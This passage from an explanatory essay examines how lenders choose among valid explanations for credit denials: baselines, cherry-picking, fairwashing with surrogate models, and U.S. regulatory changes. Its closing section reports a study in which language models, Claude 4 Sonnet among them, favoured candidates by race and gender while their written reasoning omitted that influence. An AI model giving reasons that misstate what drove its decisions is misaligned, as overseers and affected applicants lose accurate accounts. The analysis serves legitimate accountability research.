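| Card utilisation | 20 | 26 | 6 | 38 | 18 |
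| Length of history | 15 | 22 | 7 | 28 | 13 |
| Inquiries | 20 | 22 | 2 | 31 | 11 |
| Income | 20 | 23 | 3 | 32 | 12 |
| Job tenure | 10 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| School default rate | 5 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 122 | 32 | 160 | 70 |

A lender that denies a woman credit and gives four reasons may list different ones depending on whom it compares her with. If it compares her with barely approved applicants, the notice lists school default rate, length of history, card utilisation (the share of her credit limit that she is using) and job tenure. If it compares her with all applicants, the notice lists card utilisation, length of history, income and inquiries. The school default rate falls from first to fifth, so the notice omits it.

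Alice's college puts her 10 points below both groups, because each averages 15 on that factor. On every other factor, applicants as a whole score higher than those who barely passed, so her other shortfalls are larger when she is compared with all applicants. Her college therefore accounts for 31% of her total shortfall against those who barely passed and 14% against all applicants, though Alice and the model are the same in both comparisons.

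Shanklin and colleagues think a refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her, and the first baseline fits that question. But an honest lender might well choose the second to give Alice something to work on. If she raised her points for card utilisation and length of history to the average of all applicants, she would gain 31 points and pass with 121. If she matched the barely approved applicants on all four factors in the first notice, she would have 117 and the lender would refuse her again. She also can't change which college she went to.

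### Is the second notice lawful?

In the lender's favor, it used a method that the interpretation names and reported the factors that this method ranked highest. The interpretation does not require a specific number of reasons but states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". ECOA's section 706(e) also protects a lender from liability for acts done in good faith in conformity with an official interpretation.

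The rule that no principal reason may be missing doesn't require the lender to list the school default rate merely because it is the largest factor under the other accepted baseline. If ranking in the top four under one accepted method made a factor principal, the lender would have to combine the two lists, and for Alice the combined list contains all six factors. The CFPB is unlikely to have offered a choice of methods if every lender had to run both.

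A better argument against the notice uses only the second baseline, where Alice's shortfalls are 18, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 6. The school default rate, at 10, is one point behind inquiries, and the only clear gap near the bottom of the list comes after it. The four-reason limit is advice about what helps the reader, whereas the rule against leaving out a principal reason is mandatory. A lender that includes a shortfall of 11 and omits one of 10 would struggle to explain why only the first is principal. If the omitted factor might also interest a civil rights lawyer, a court could reasonably ask why the lender did not add a fifth reason.

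The second notice is probably lawful if the lender uses the same baseline and cut-off for everyone. The word "principal" implies some cut-off, and the regulator suggests four reasons. Giving a fifth would be safer and would have almost no downside for a lender with nothing to hide.

The lender's name for the factor also matters. An applicant who reads "education" or "credit profile" won't guess that the lender looked up how often other people from her college defaulted, so the notice should name that default rate. The first notice would name it only if the lender avoided a vaguer label.

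### Choosing the baseline after seeing the result

Suppose the lender computes both lists for Alice, sees the school default rate at the top of one, and sends her the other. Her notice is identical to the one she would have received from a lender that always uses the second baseline.

One view is that this changes nothing, because Regulation B regulates what the notice contains and every reason in it is real. The interpretation accepts both methods without requiring a lender to pick one in advance, apply it to everyone or record which one it used. It allows a lender to calculate the averages while developing or using the system, but that provision doesn't address the choice of method.

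The opposing view is that this lender used neither method. The interpretation accepts methods for selecting the principal reasons, but this lender chose the list that left out the college. The college's rank mattered only because a high rank made the lender want to hide it. This view seems stronger, because otherwise the rule against omitting a principal reason would not protect applicants whenever one of the two baselines happened to leave that reason out. The lender would also struggle to claim the good-faith protection of section 706(e), which a lender with a settled method could invoke.

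Even so, banning case-by-case choices of baseline would not help Alice. The college's average is 15 both among all applicants and among the barely approved, while the averages for all the other factors are higher among all applicants. The college therefore never ranks higher against all applicants than against the barely approved, whoever the applicant is. A lender that wants to keep the college out of its notices can adopt the all-applicant baseline for everybody when it builds the scorecard, without looking at anyone's result. If it then uses that baseline consistently, it will leave the college out as often as if it had chosen case by case.

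Choosing the baseline case by case helps a lender more than using one baseline for everyone only if it wants to hide different factors from different applicants. For example, credit inquiries tend to rank lower on the list of reasons when a denied applicant is compared with barely approved ones, so the lender could use that baseline for an applicant from whom it wants to hide inquiries.

Why the lender chose a baseline therefore matters more than when it did. A lender that picked the second baseline because it gives more useful advice has complied, while one that picked it to hide the college has engaged in adversarial compliance, possibly without breaking section 1002.9. Only the lender's internal records would show the difference, such as a comparison of the two baselines or an email about which factors would look bad if disclosed.

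Using averages at least rules out Bob's cruder option of choosing whether to compare Alice with one approved man or one approved woman. Some of the people who barely qualify for his loans will be men, so their average for gender is above Alice's zero and she has a shortfall on that factor. Comparing her only with the approved woman would remove that shortfall, but this comparison is not substantially similar to either of the named methods.

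### Models without points

Both named methods assume that the applicant has a score on each factor, as in a scorecard. The bank with several hundred decision trees has only the shares that a post-hoc method such as SHAP assigns to each factor. The interpretation would accept reasons based on these shares if they were substantially similar to the results of one of the named methods, but nobody can check this because the named methods can't be run on such a model.

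The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03, released in May 2022, states that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. It adds that ECOA and Regulation B do not allow lenders to use such algorithms if they cannot give accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. According to a footnote in the Federal Register text, post-hoc explanations approximate the model, and lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

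Validation would expose a SHAP-type explanation that misrepresents the model. It would not settle Alice's case, since both of her notices are accurate.

In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB explained that lenders may not tick the closest reason on its sample forms' checklist of common reasons if it is not the real one. They must change the form or write in the actual reason, even when it would surprise the applicant. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would likely not be enough, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future earnings. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would likely have to give details such as the type of business, and not just "purchasing history". In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit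 of limiting credit lines based on purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Both circulars dealt with wrong or vague reasons, but neither discussed how to choose between baselines. The second came closest, warning against explanations that "obfuscate the principal reason(s)". In early 2025, however, CFPB examiners told some lenders to test how they selected reasons.

### The withdrawal of the circulars

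On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars in a notice covering 67 documents, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It now lists both circulars in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to Forvis Mazars' *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, & Advisory Opinions* (2025), the agency wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal may not be permanent, since the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes a continuing review after which the CFPB could decide to retain some of the documents.

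The circulars were general statements of policy and did not bind lenders by themselves. Much of their content came from Regulation B or its official interpretation, and the withdrawal changed neither.

| Point in the circulars | Basis after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Reasons must describe the factors actually scored | Official interpretation |
| A lender may not tick the closest reason on a form | Appendix C to Regulation B |
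| A complex model is no excuse | Regulation B makes no exception for complex models |
| A lender must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | No equivalent in the interpretation of section 1002.9 |
| "Insufficient projected income" will not do for a profession | Inference from the accuracy rule |

The duty to give accurate principal reasons has not changed. Lenders have mainly lost a clear statement of how the regulator applied that duty to machine learning, and applicants have lost a document to cite. The fourth row matters most for complex models. A lender can still break the accuracy rule by relying on a bad post-hoc explanation, but the interpretation now contains no instruction to check the explanation.

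### The April 2026 rule on disparate impact

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and removes disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The announced changes do not include adverse action notices, and CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's summary page for Regulation B, still lists these notices.

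The CFPB bases its argument on the text of ECOA. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and in employment law, looking in each statute for language about effects. ECOA has no such language, the CFPB argues, and the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied only on legislative history. That history is fairly explicit, though, since the Senate report on the 1976 amendments left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement* describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

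The rule doesn't help Bob, whose model openly takes points from women. The school default rate, by contrast, is neutral on its face, but it lowers Black applicants' scores as a group if they have more often attended colleges with high default rates. Massachusetts made a similar allegation against the student lender Earnest in 2025. Before the rule, an applicant who found the school default rate on her notice could have cited Regulation B in a disparate-impact claim. Under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, she would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

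This makes the first notice less useful to Alice under federal law, which gives the lender less reason to send the second. It may also make the choice of baseline riskier for a lender with something to hide. An intentional-discrimination claim depends on evidence of motive, and a record showing that the lender picked a baseline to keep the college out of its notices would help prove that motive.

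Lenders also can't be sure that disparate-impact liability is gone. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to challenge the rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Consumer Law Center, which published that announcement, is one of the organisations representing them. This suit is the second of its kind, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

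Disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act are still possible for home loans, and states have their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general pledged to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

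In a less noticed change on 1 May 2026, the CFPB cut several items, including the reasons for denial, from the data on small-business loans that another part of Regulation B requires lenders to report, saying that collecting them raised the cost of credit. Outsiders can't tell from one notice whether a lender tends to leave out a particular factor, but thousands of reported reasons might have given them a first indication, at least for business borrowers.

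## Choosing one explanation among many valid ones

The baseline for a credit notice is only one of the choices behind an explanation, and no regulator has named acceptable options for most of the others. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a deployer can get a different explanation without changing its model or data. It can switch methods, change the settings of its current method, or rerun a method that uses random numbers. The resulting explanations may differ widely, and all can be technically correct.

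They can all be correct because a large model, unlike Bob's list of points, generally has no single "true internal reason" for a decision. Every explanation method therefore has to assume something about what makes a factor important, and different methods assume different things.

### Eight answers for one applicant

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset that records 14 facts about each person. They list the counterfactuals that eight programs, or versions of programs, produced for that refusal. One program changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 facts and was the only one of the eight to change sex.

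The programs differ partly because some count the changed facts (sparsity) and others add up the sizes of the changes (proximity). Some also look for plausibility, meaning that the changed record should resemble a real person. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) gives an example from census data in which a model predicts that a 26-year-old widow earns less than $50,000 a year. Two versions of one program changed a single fact, giving her a capital gain of $8,614. Another program changed her record to that of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married and was listed as a wife.

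Both answers are valid because either change would reverse the prediction. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that, beyond checking validity, researchers have no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals by a single measure.

### How far the methods disagree

Early studies of disagreement between explanations compared feature attributions. According to Brughmans and colleagues, Neely and co-authors were the first to measure this disagreement, in 2021. On text data, they found rank correlations between methods of only 0.19 to 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

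Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often run into disagreement between explanation methods. They then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on several datasets. On COMPAS, which has seven facts about each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of those facts for multiple defendants, so facts near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 facts about each loan applicant.

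The same work is sometimes cited for high agreement on which factors matter, rather than on their order. Brughmans and colleagues report that 79% to 100% of the top five factors matched. But COMPAS has only seven factors, so any two lists of five share at least three, and agreement there could not have fallen below 60%.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A deployer with no principled way of choosing is therefore not unusual, or at least was not in 2022.

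Brughmans and colleagues measured how much freedom the disagreement gives a deployer. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 predictions of each model with twelve methods. Ten of these were counterfactual programs. The other two were SHAP, for which they counted the top seven factors, and Anchors, which produces if-then rules. For each prediction, they calculated the share of features that at least one explanation left out and the share that at least one explanation included.

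| Methods to choose from | Features the deployer could leave out | Features the deployer could include |
|---|---|---|
| Four programs that only minimise the change | 97.0–97.8% | 35.6–37.4% |
| All ten counterfactual programs | 99.6% | 62.1–63.3% |
| All ten, plus SHAP and Anchors | 99.8–99.9% | 72.8–73.9% |

The figures are averages over the 40 datasets, and the ranges cover the two models.

The middle column overstates how much a deployer could hide, because counterfactuals are short and leave out most features anyway. The program that changed the fewest features changed only 14% to 16% of them on average, so it left out about 85% by itself. Leaving out a feature that no explanation would have mentioned hides nothing. The increase from 85% to 99.6% matters more. It means that for almost every prediction, no feature appeared in the answers of all ten programs, so the deployer could have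 avoided disclosing any given feature, however decisive. On German Credit the figure was 100% for both models. But some of the alternative explanations would have been as odd as the male wife, and a lender could hardly send those.

Brughmans and colleagues think feature attributions make it harder to hide a feature, because every feature gets a share. This is true of a full list, but an American credit notice usually stops after about four reasons, so the ranking determines which features the applicant sees.

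Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a lender can get a different ranking without switching methods. They ran SHAP five times for each person on the same model and compared the runs in pairs. Each run drew a new sample of 100 other people's records as the baseline, which SHAP calls background data. SHAP's tutorials commonly use a sample of this size.

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on a neural model gave different top factors in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling technique reduced this to 32.0%. Results were more stable on German Credit and a diabetes dataset, where the usual top factor came first in about 96% to 97% of runs, compared with 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit with ordinary sampling. Hwang and colleagues open with an applicant from German Credit whose top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit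 lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. This must be an extreme case, given how rarely the top factor changed on that dataset.

The rankings probably change because many factors have nearly equal shares, so small fluctuations reorder them. They changed even for people whose outcome the model predicted with near certainty. Summarising the background data into a fixed set of typical records makes the runs agree much better, but the resulting ranking often differs from the one calculated with the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, in 78% to 90% of the comparisons, the top three factors in the two rankings differed by more than a benchmark for mildly shuffled rankings.

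Rerunning also takes little computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for one run over 9,000 borrowers, or roughly ten seconds per person, so a lender that dislikes the reasons for one refusal could have a new list almost at once.

### A definition of cherry-picking

A deployer has to send some explanation, so choosing one cannot be wrong in itself. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by comparing the explanation the deployer sent with the one its own ranking rule puts first.

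They start with the candidates, which they call the admissible explanation space. Let F be the set of models the deployer considers and A the set of explanation methods. For a person x, the space contains whatever each method returns for each model:

E(x) = { a_f(x) : f in F, a in A }

Here a_f(x) is the explanation that method a returns for model f and person x. If a method uses random numbers, each random seed counts as a separate method, so every method returns exactly one explanation for a given model and person. In Alice's case, F should contain only the model that refused her, since no other model made a decision about her.

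A utility function u(x, e) then scores each candidate e, with higher scores for better explanations. The deployer ranks the candidates by score and breaks ties with a fixed rule. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first, meaning the deployer sent it despite having a better one by its own standard. The definition is strict, because even sending the second-best of a thousand candidates counts.

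It also assumes that the explanation specification (the full set of models, methods, settings and seeds, plus the ranking rule) is sound and that the deployer fixed it independently of the results.

### Changing the rule after seeing the candidates

Hinns and colleagues give an example of what happens if the deployer has not fixed it. A 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job is refused a loan. Any one of five counterfactual changes would have got her the loan.

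| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Facts changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | | | | |
| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
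| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

Suppose the lender's rule is to choose the explanation that changes the fewest facts, with ties going to the lower number. Then e1 ranks first, and the applicant learns that a man with €3,000 more would have got the loan. A lender that would rather not mention gender could send e3 instead, and she would learn that she needed to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older. That is cherry-picking, because e3 ranks third under the lender's own rule.

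The lender can avoid this problem by announcing a different rule. It rescales income and age so that the lowest value of each in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, counts a change of gender or job type as 1, and calculates the straight-line distance from the applicant to each candidate. For e1 this gives √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044, and for e3 it gives √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025. Now e3 ranks first, so the lender can say that it sent the best explanation.

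Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the lender withholds the rule it really used. The distance rule is a standard choice, and it has an advantage over counting changes, which leaves three of the five candidates tied. But the rescaling favours gradual changes, since becoming a man counts as much as a raise of €10,000, which is the whole range of incomes in the table.

The result also depends on which candidates the software finds. Suppose it had found a sixth, in which the applicant earns €45,000 in a permanent job at the age of 30. This candidate would not come close to winning, but it would double the range of incomes, and the distances would become 1.011 for e1 and 1.021 for e3. So e1 would win again under the same distance rule. A lender that announces only that it uses distance therefore still has room to choose, because it has not said which range it uses for rescaling.

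Bob wouldn't need a close result. His model gives points for income up to €40,000 and for job tenure up to five years. If he rescales by those ranges, the extra €10,000 and two years in his letter to Alice are a distance of √(0.25² + 0.4²) = 0.47, while being a man is a distance of 1. If Bob had adopted this rule for all applicants before Alice applied, his letter would rank first. A lender can similarly keep a factor out of its notices by choosing a convenient baseline for everyone.

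A further difficulty is that the definition refers to the rule the deployer really used, not the one it announces. If Bob's real rule is "as few changes as possible, but never gender", then his letter is the best candidate under that rule and is not cherry-picked. Only the assumption that the specification is sound excludes this case. Hinns and colleagues leave soundness to be settled separately for each field of use and set aside whether a specification is fair. Their definition therefore works well against a lender that departs from a good rule but does little against one that follows a bad rule.

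### Ties

Three candidates in the table change three facts each. Without e1, e2 would rank first because of its lower number, and a lender that sent e3 would be cherry-picking. This seems harsh, since e3 is just as good by the lender's own measure and requires less of the applicant on income and age. Hinns and colleagues accept that any rule for breaking ties is arbitrary and that ties do not by themselves imply cherry-picking. They take frequent ties as a sign that the ranking rule is too coarse.

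A lender with no fixed tie-breaking rule is more worrying. It could decide each tie as it arises and always avoid candidates like e4, which changes gender. It would then hide gender whenever a tie allowed it, without ever sending an explanation that was worse by its own measure. The definition does not settle this case, because without a tie-breaking rule the candidates have no complete ranking.

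### No ranking rule

Without a rule for ranking valid explanations, nobody can say whether the deployer cherry-picked. Requiring the most faithful explanation, the one that best reflects how the model behaves, may not settle the choice, because Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a model adds 6 points of risk for a missed payment, a court judgment or both, and 4 points for a credit card near its limit. An applicant with all three scores 10 points, and the lender may name only one reason. One test removes the named factor and measures how far the score falls. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, because the judgment still adds the 6 points, but removing the card debt lowers the score by 4, so by this test the card is the better reason. Another test keeps only the named factor and measures how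 much of the score remains. The missed payment alone gives 6 points and the card alone gives 4, so by this test the missed payment is the better reason.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs its own justification, based on the form of the explanation, the legal rules on its content and the purposes of disclosure. They applied this approach to a feature-attribution procedure that uses an approved person as the baseline, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for credit notices. They found that the setting justified some of the choices made in the procedure and left others open.

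A more modest fallback is to discard any candidate that is worse than another on at least one criterion and no better on the rest. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes this as a way to shorten the list of candidates. In the loan table, e1 has fewer changes and a smaller distance than e2, e4 and e5, so those three are discarded. A lender that sends one of them can't defend it on either criterion. But e1 and e3 both stay on the list, so the lender can still decide whether the applicant hears about gender.

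### Leaving out what the applicant cannot change

Some lenders may exclude gender from their counterfactuals for the applicant's sake, since telling a woman that she would have been approved as a man gives her nothing she can act on. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an early proposal to use counterfactuals under the GDPR, warned that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to know. The program DiCE lets its user list the features that may change, so excluding gender takes a single setting. This exclusion may also improve the counterfactuals' scores on researchers' quality measures, because the program has fewer combinations to search.

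A lender that fixes this exclusion in advance and applies it to everyone does not cherry-pick. In the loan table, only e2 and e3 would remain. Excluding age as well would leave none, though one could argue for keeping age because it rises by itself.

Excluding gender is a problem because it removes gender from letters only when gender affected the decision. If a model ignores gender, changing it never helps an applicant, so the smallest change that would reverse the decision never includes it, though a program that searches at random may include it by accident.

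This makes the letter better advice but a worse account of the reasons. The lender can serve both purposes by sending e3 as advice and adding that the model also treats men and women differently. The 2017 proposal suggested giving people several counterfactuals. A lender that excludes gender only for the applicant's benefit has no reason to withhold that sentence. In Europe it probably has to include it anyway, given the CJEU's demand for "all relevant information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

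### Default settings

In its random mode, DiCE replaces one of the person's values with a value from another record and checks whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, DiCE replaces two values, then three, and stops as soon as the decision changes. A lender that runs it once with a preset seed has only one candidate, which ranks first by default, so the lender can't be cherry-picking even if that candidate happens to leave out gender. A lender that tries ten seeds and sends the candidate it likes best may send the same explanation, but whether it has cherry-picked depends on how the other nine candidates rank.

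Default settings can also determine which reasons are listed. When two factors have equal shares, their order may depend on how the software sorts them, as it did in Hwang and colleagues' calculations. An applicant could then receive one reason instead of another because of the order of the columns in a database.

Such accidents become adversarial compliance only if the lender notices that the default setting leaves an awkward factor out of the letters and keeps the setting for that reason.

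### Where intent matters

The definition of cherry-picking does not refer to motive. A clerk who copies e3 from the wrong row by mistake has sent a cherry-picked explanation. But if Bob chose a distance rule to hide gender and then followed it faithfully, his explanation is not cherry-picked. Cherry-picking can therefore happen without adversarial compliance, and vice versa.

The deployer's motive matters less for whether the explanation is lawful. Neither the CJEU's reading of the GDPR nor the interpretation of Regulation B exempts well-meaning deployers, although Regulation B excuses some clerical errors.

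When a claim under American law depends on motive, as in intentional discrimination, a ranking rule fixed in advance is a useful point of comparison. A single departure from the rule could be a clerical mistake, but a lender that departs from it only when the top-ranked explanation mentions gender will find it hard to attribute the pattern to clerical error.

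## Explanations drawn from a stand-in model

A cherry-picked explanation, such as Bob's letter about income and job tenure, is still true of the model that made the decision, but an explanation drawn from a surrogate may be true only of the surrogate. A deployer that fairwashes with a surrogate shows people a stand-in that usually agrees with the real model but treats groups more equally.

*Fairwashing* (2019) defines a surrogate as fairwashing a model if its fidelity to the model is high and its unfairness is significantly lower than the model's. The paper measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, a measure known as statistical parity.

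Bob's rule "we lend to people who earn at least €35,000", which matched his model on eight of ten past applicants, shows the effect on a small scale. The model refused all four women. Suppose it approved three of the six men, or 50%. The rule approves the same three men and two of the women, which is 50% of each group, so the model's 50-point gap between men and women does not appear in the rule's decisions.

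Bob can truthfully say that the rule agrees with his model for 80% of the applicants he tested. If he tells Alice that he refused her for earning less than €35,000, he gives a false reason, because the model would have refused her even at €35,000. That reason is easier to attack in court than the cherry-picked letter, because the CJEU requires the principles "actually applied" and Regulation B the factors "actually considered or scored", and the model did not use the €35,000 cut-off. Bob is safer if he publishes the rule with its agreement rate and lets Alice conclude that it explains her refusal.

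A surrogate explanation can also be cherry-picked, for example if Bob ranks his surrogates by fidelity and then shows a less faithful one because it looks fairer.

### How much a faithful surrogate can hide

A fidelity of 80% might make a reader suspicious, but a surrogate with higher fidelity can also look much fairer than the model. Suppose Bob's past applicants were 50 men and 50 women, and his model approved 30 of the men and 15 of the women. His software builds three short rules, none of which mentions gender.

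| | Men approved | Women approved | Disagreements with the model | Fidelity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's model | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | | | 30 points |
| Rule A | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 | 92% | 30 points |
| Rule B | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 10 | 90% | 10 points |
| Rule C | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 | 90% | 50 points |

Rule A's mistakes cancel out within each group. Rule B refuses five men the model approved and approves five women the model refused, and Rule C does the opposite. A reader who sees only the fidelity figures has little reason to prefer one rule, but Rule B makes Bob look three times as fair as he is.

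Researchers call the collection of models that perform about as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(e) is the error of surrogate e in imitating the model, e* is the best surrogate and τ is a tolerance, the set is

R = { e : L(e) ≤ (1 + τ) · L(e*) }

If L is the share of disagreements, Rule A has an error of 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.25, the limit is 0.10, so all three rules belong to the set, and their unfairness ranges from 10 to 50 points. The lower end matters for fairwashing because Bob can choose a flattering surrogate only if the set includes one far below the model's own 30 points.

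A surrogate's fidelity limits how much it can change the gap between two groups' approval rates. With 50 people in each group, every disagreement between the surrogate and the model moves one group's rate by two points, so a surrogate with fidelity φ can change the gap by at most 2(1 − φ), which is 20 points at 90%. Small groups are easier to misrepresent. If only ten of the 100 applicants were women and the model approved three of them, a surrogate that approved three more and otherwise matched the model would raise the women's rate to the men's 60% with a fidelity of 97%.

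These are upper limits, since a short, readable rule may not be able to confine its errors to such convenient cases. Experiments are needed to test whether real surrogates can.

### The 2021 experiments

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested this on four public datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (NeurIPS 2021). They trained four types of complex model on each dataset, three built from many decision trees and one neural network. They looked for readable surrogates (weighted sums, decision trees and lists of if-then rules) that imitated each model as closely as possible while staying under a limit on unfairness. They repeated this for 300 limits and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

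The table shows the models' gaps in favourable or positive predictions. The last column gives the fidelity of weighted-sum surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model, by whichever of four fairness measures the researchers used.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups compared | Model's gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
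| Marketing | 41,175 | Opens a term deposit | Aged 30–60, others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Reoffends within two years | Black, white | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | Defaults on a card | Women, men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

Default Credit, the only lending dataset, is weak evidence because its models were almost fair to begin with, and halving their gap changed it by little more than a point. The 81% figure for COMPAS understates the danger because it comes from equalised odds, a strict measure that compares two kinds of error rate at once. In the detailed results of Aïvodji and colleagues, the COMPAS surrogates kept a fidelity of about 93% to 94% on the other three measures. Limiting unfairness lowered that fidelity by less than 0.2% compared with an unrestricted surrogate, so a company could have reported a fidelity as good as an honest company's.

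The surrogates also generalized to new people. The researchers built each one on 16.5% of the records, called the suing group because its members might complain, and tested it on another 16.5%. Fidelity and unfairness were similar in both groups, so a company could reuse a flattering rule prepared in response to one complaint for later applicants.

The same was often true when the model changed. On Adult Income, a surrogate made for the neural network had 95% fidelity to that network and 93% to 95% fidelity to the three tree-based models. That is not very surprising, because those models gave the same answer as the network for about 95% of people. On COMPAS, many combinations of models and fairness measures yielded no surrogate that stayed under the limit. Still, a lender that retrains its model every few months on similar data would usually produce a model at least as close to the old one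 as the tree-based models were to the network, and could probably keep its old rule.

The experiments show that fairwashing is possible on public data with ordinary models. They do not show how often companies do it.

### Is fairwashing avoidable?

More recent work mostly treats fairwashing as a lasting risk of explaining a model from the outside. Hinns and colleagues conclude from earlier research that nobody can eliminate it, since any imperfect surrogate differs from the model somewhere and those differences may be larger for some groups than others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, go further and argue that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, however good the methods become. Researchers have also made discriminatory models appear harmless under feature-attribution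 methods, including SHAP and LIME.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated a known deception of this kind and used it to test a new score for explanations. The score always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones.

A deployer can avoid the problem more easily than an auditor can detect it. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), a company that deliberately searches among equally accurate models can find a much fairer one. By the same reasoning, a deployer with a flattering surrogate could use it to make the decisions. Rule B differs from Bob's model on ten applicants in 100, so lending by Rule B would lower his accuracy by at most ten points, and only if the model were right about all ten. A surrogate with 96% fidelity would lower it by at most four points. If Bob lent by Rule B, his explanation would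 be true, and the women whom Rule B approves would get their loans.

Bob may have a business reason to keep the model rather than replace it with the surrogate, because a few points of accuracy can be worth a lot of money to a lender. But then he is keeping the model because it treats some applicants differently from the surrogate, while telling the public that they are treated as the surrogate would treat them. If the surrogate is equally accurate, he doesn't have this business reason.

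### When a language model gives the reasons

Some deployers now have a language model read an application, make or recommend a decision, and write the reasons. They don't build a surrogate, but the written reasons can play the same role, because the model generates them with no guarantee that they describe what influenced the decision.

Fidelity can't show whether an explanation of a single decision gives the real reasons. For such an explanation, *Fairwashing* sets fidelity at 1 if the surrogate gives the same output as the model for that person and at 0 otherwise. Reasons given for a refusal nearly always support a refusal, so false reasons would pass too. A more informative test is to change one fact about the person, keep everything else the same, and check whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that fact.

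Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test on hiring. They gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview the person. The instructions always warned against bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

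The researchers searched the models' written justifications for keywords and had another language model review them, and found no mention of race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before answering, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10% to 11% more often. On 63 résumés its decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning did not mention the signal. Some of those flips may have been random, since language models can answer the same question differently, but randomness would not favour the same groups every time.

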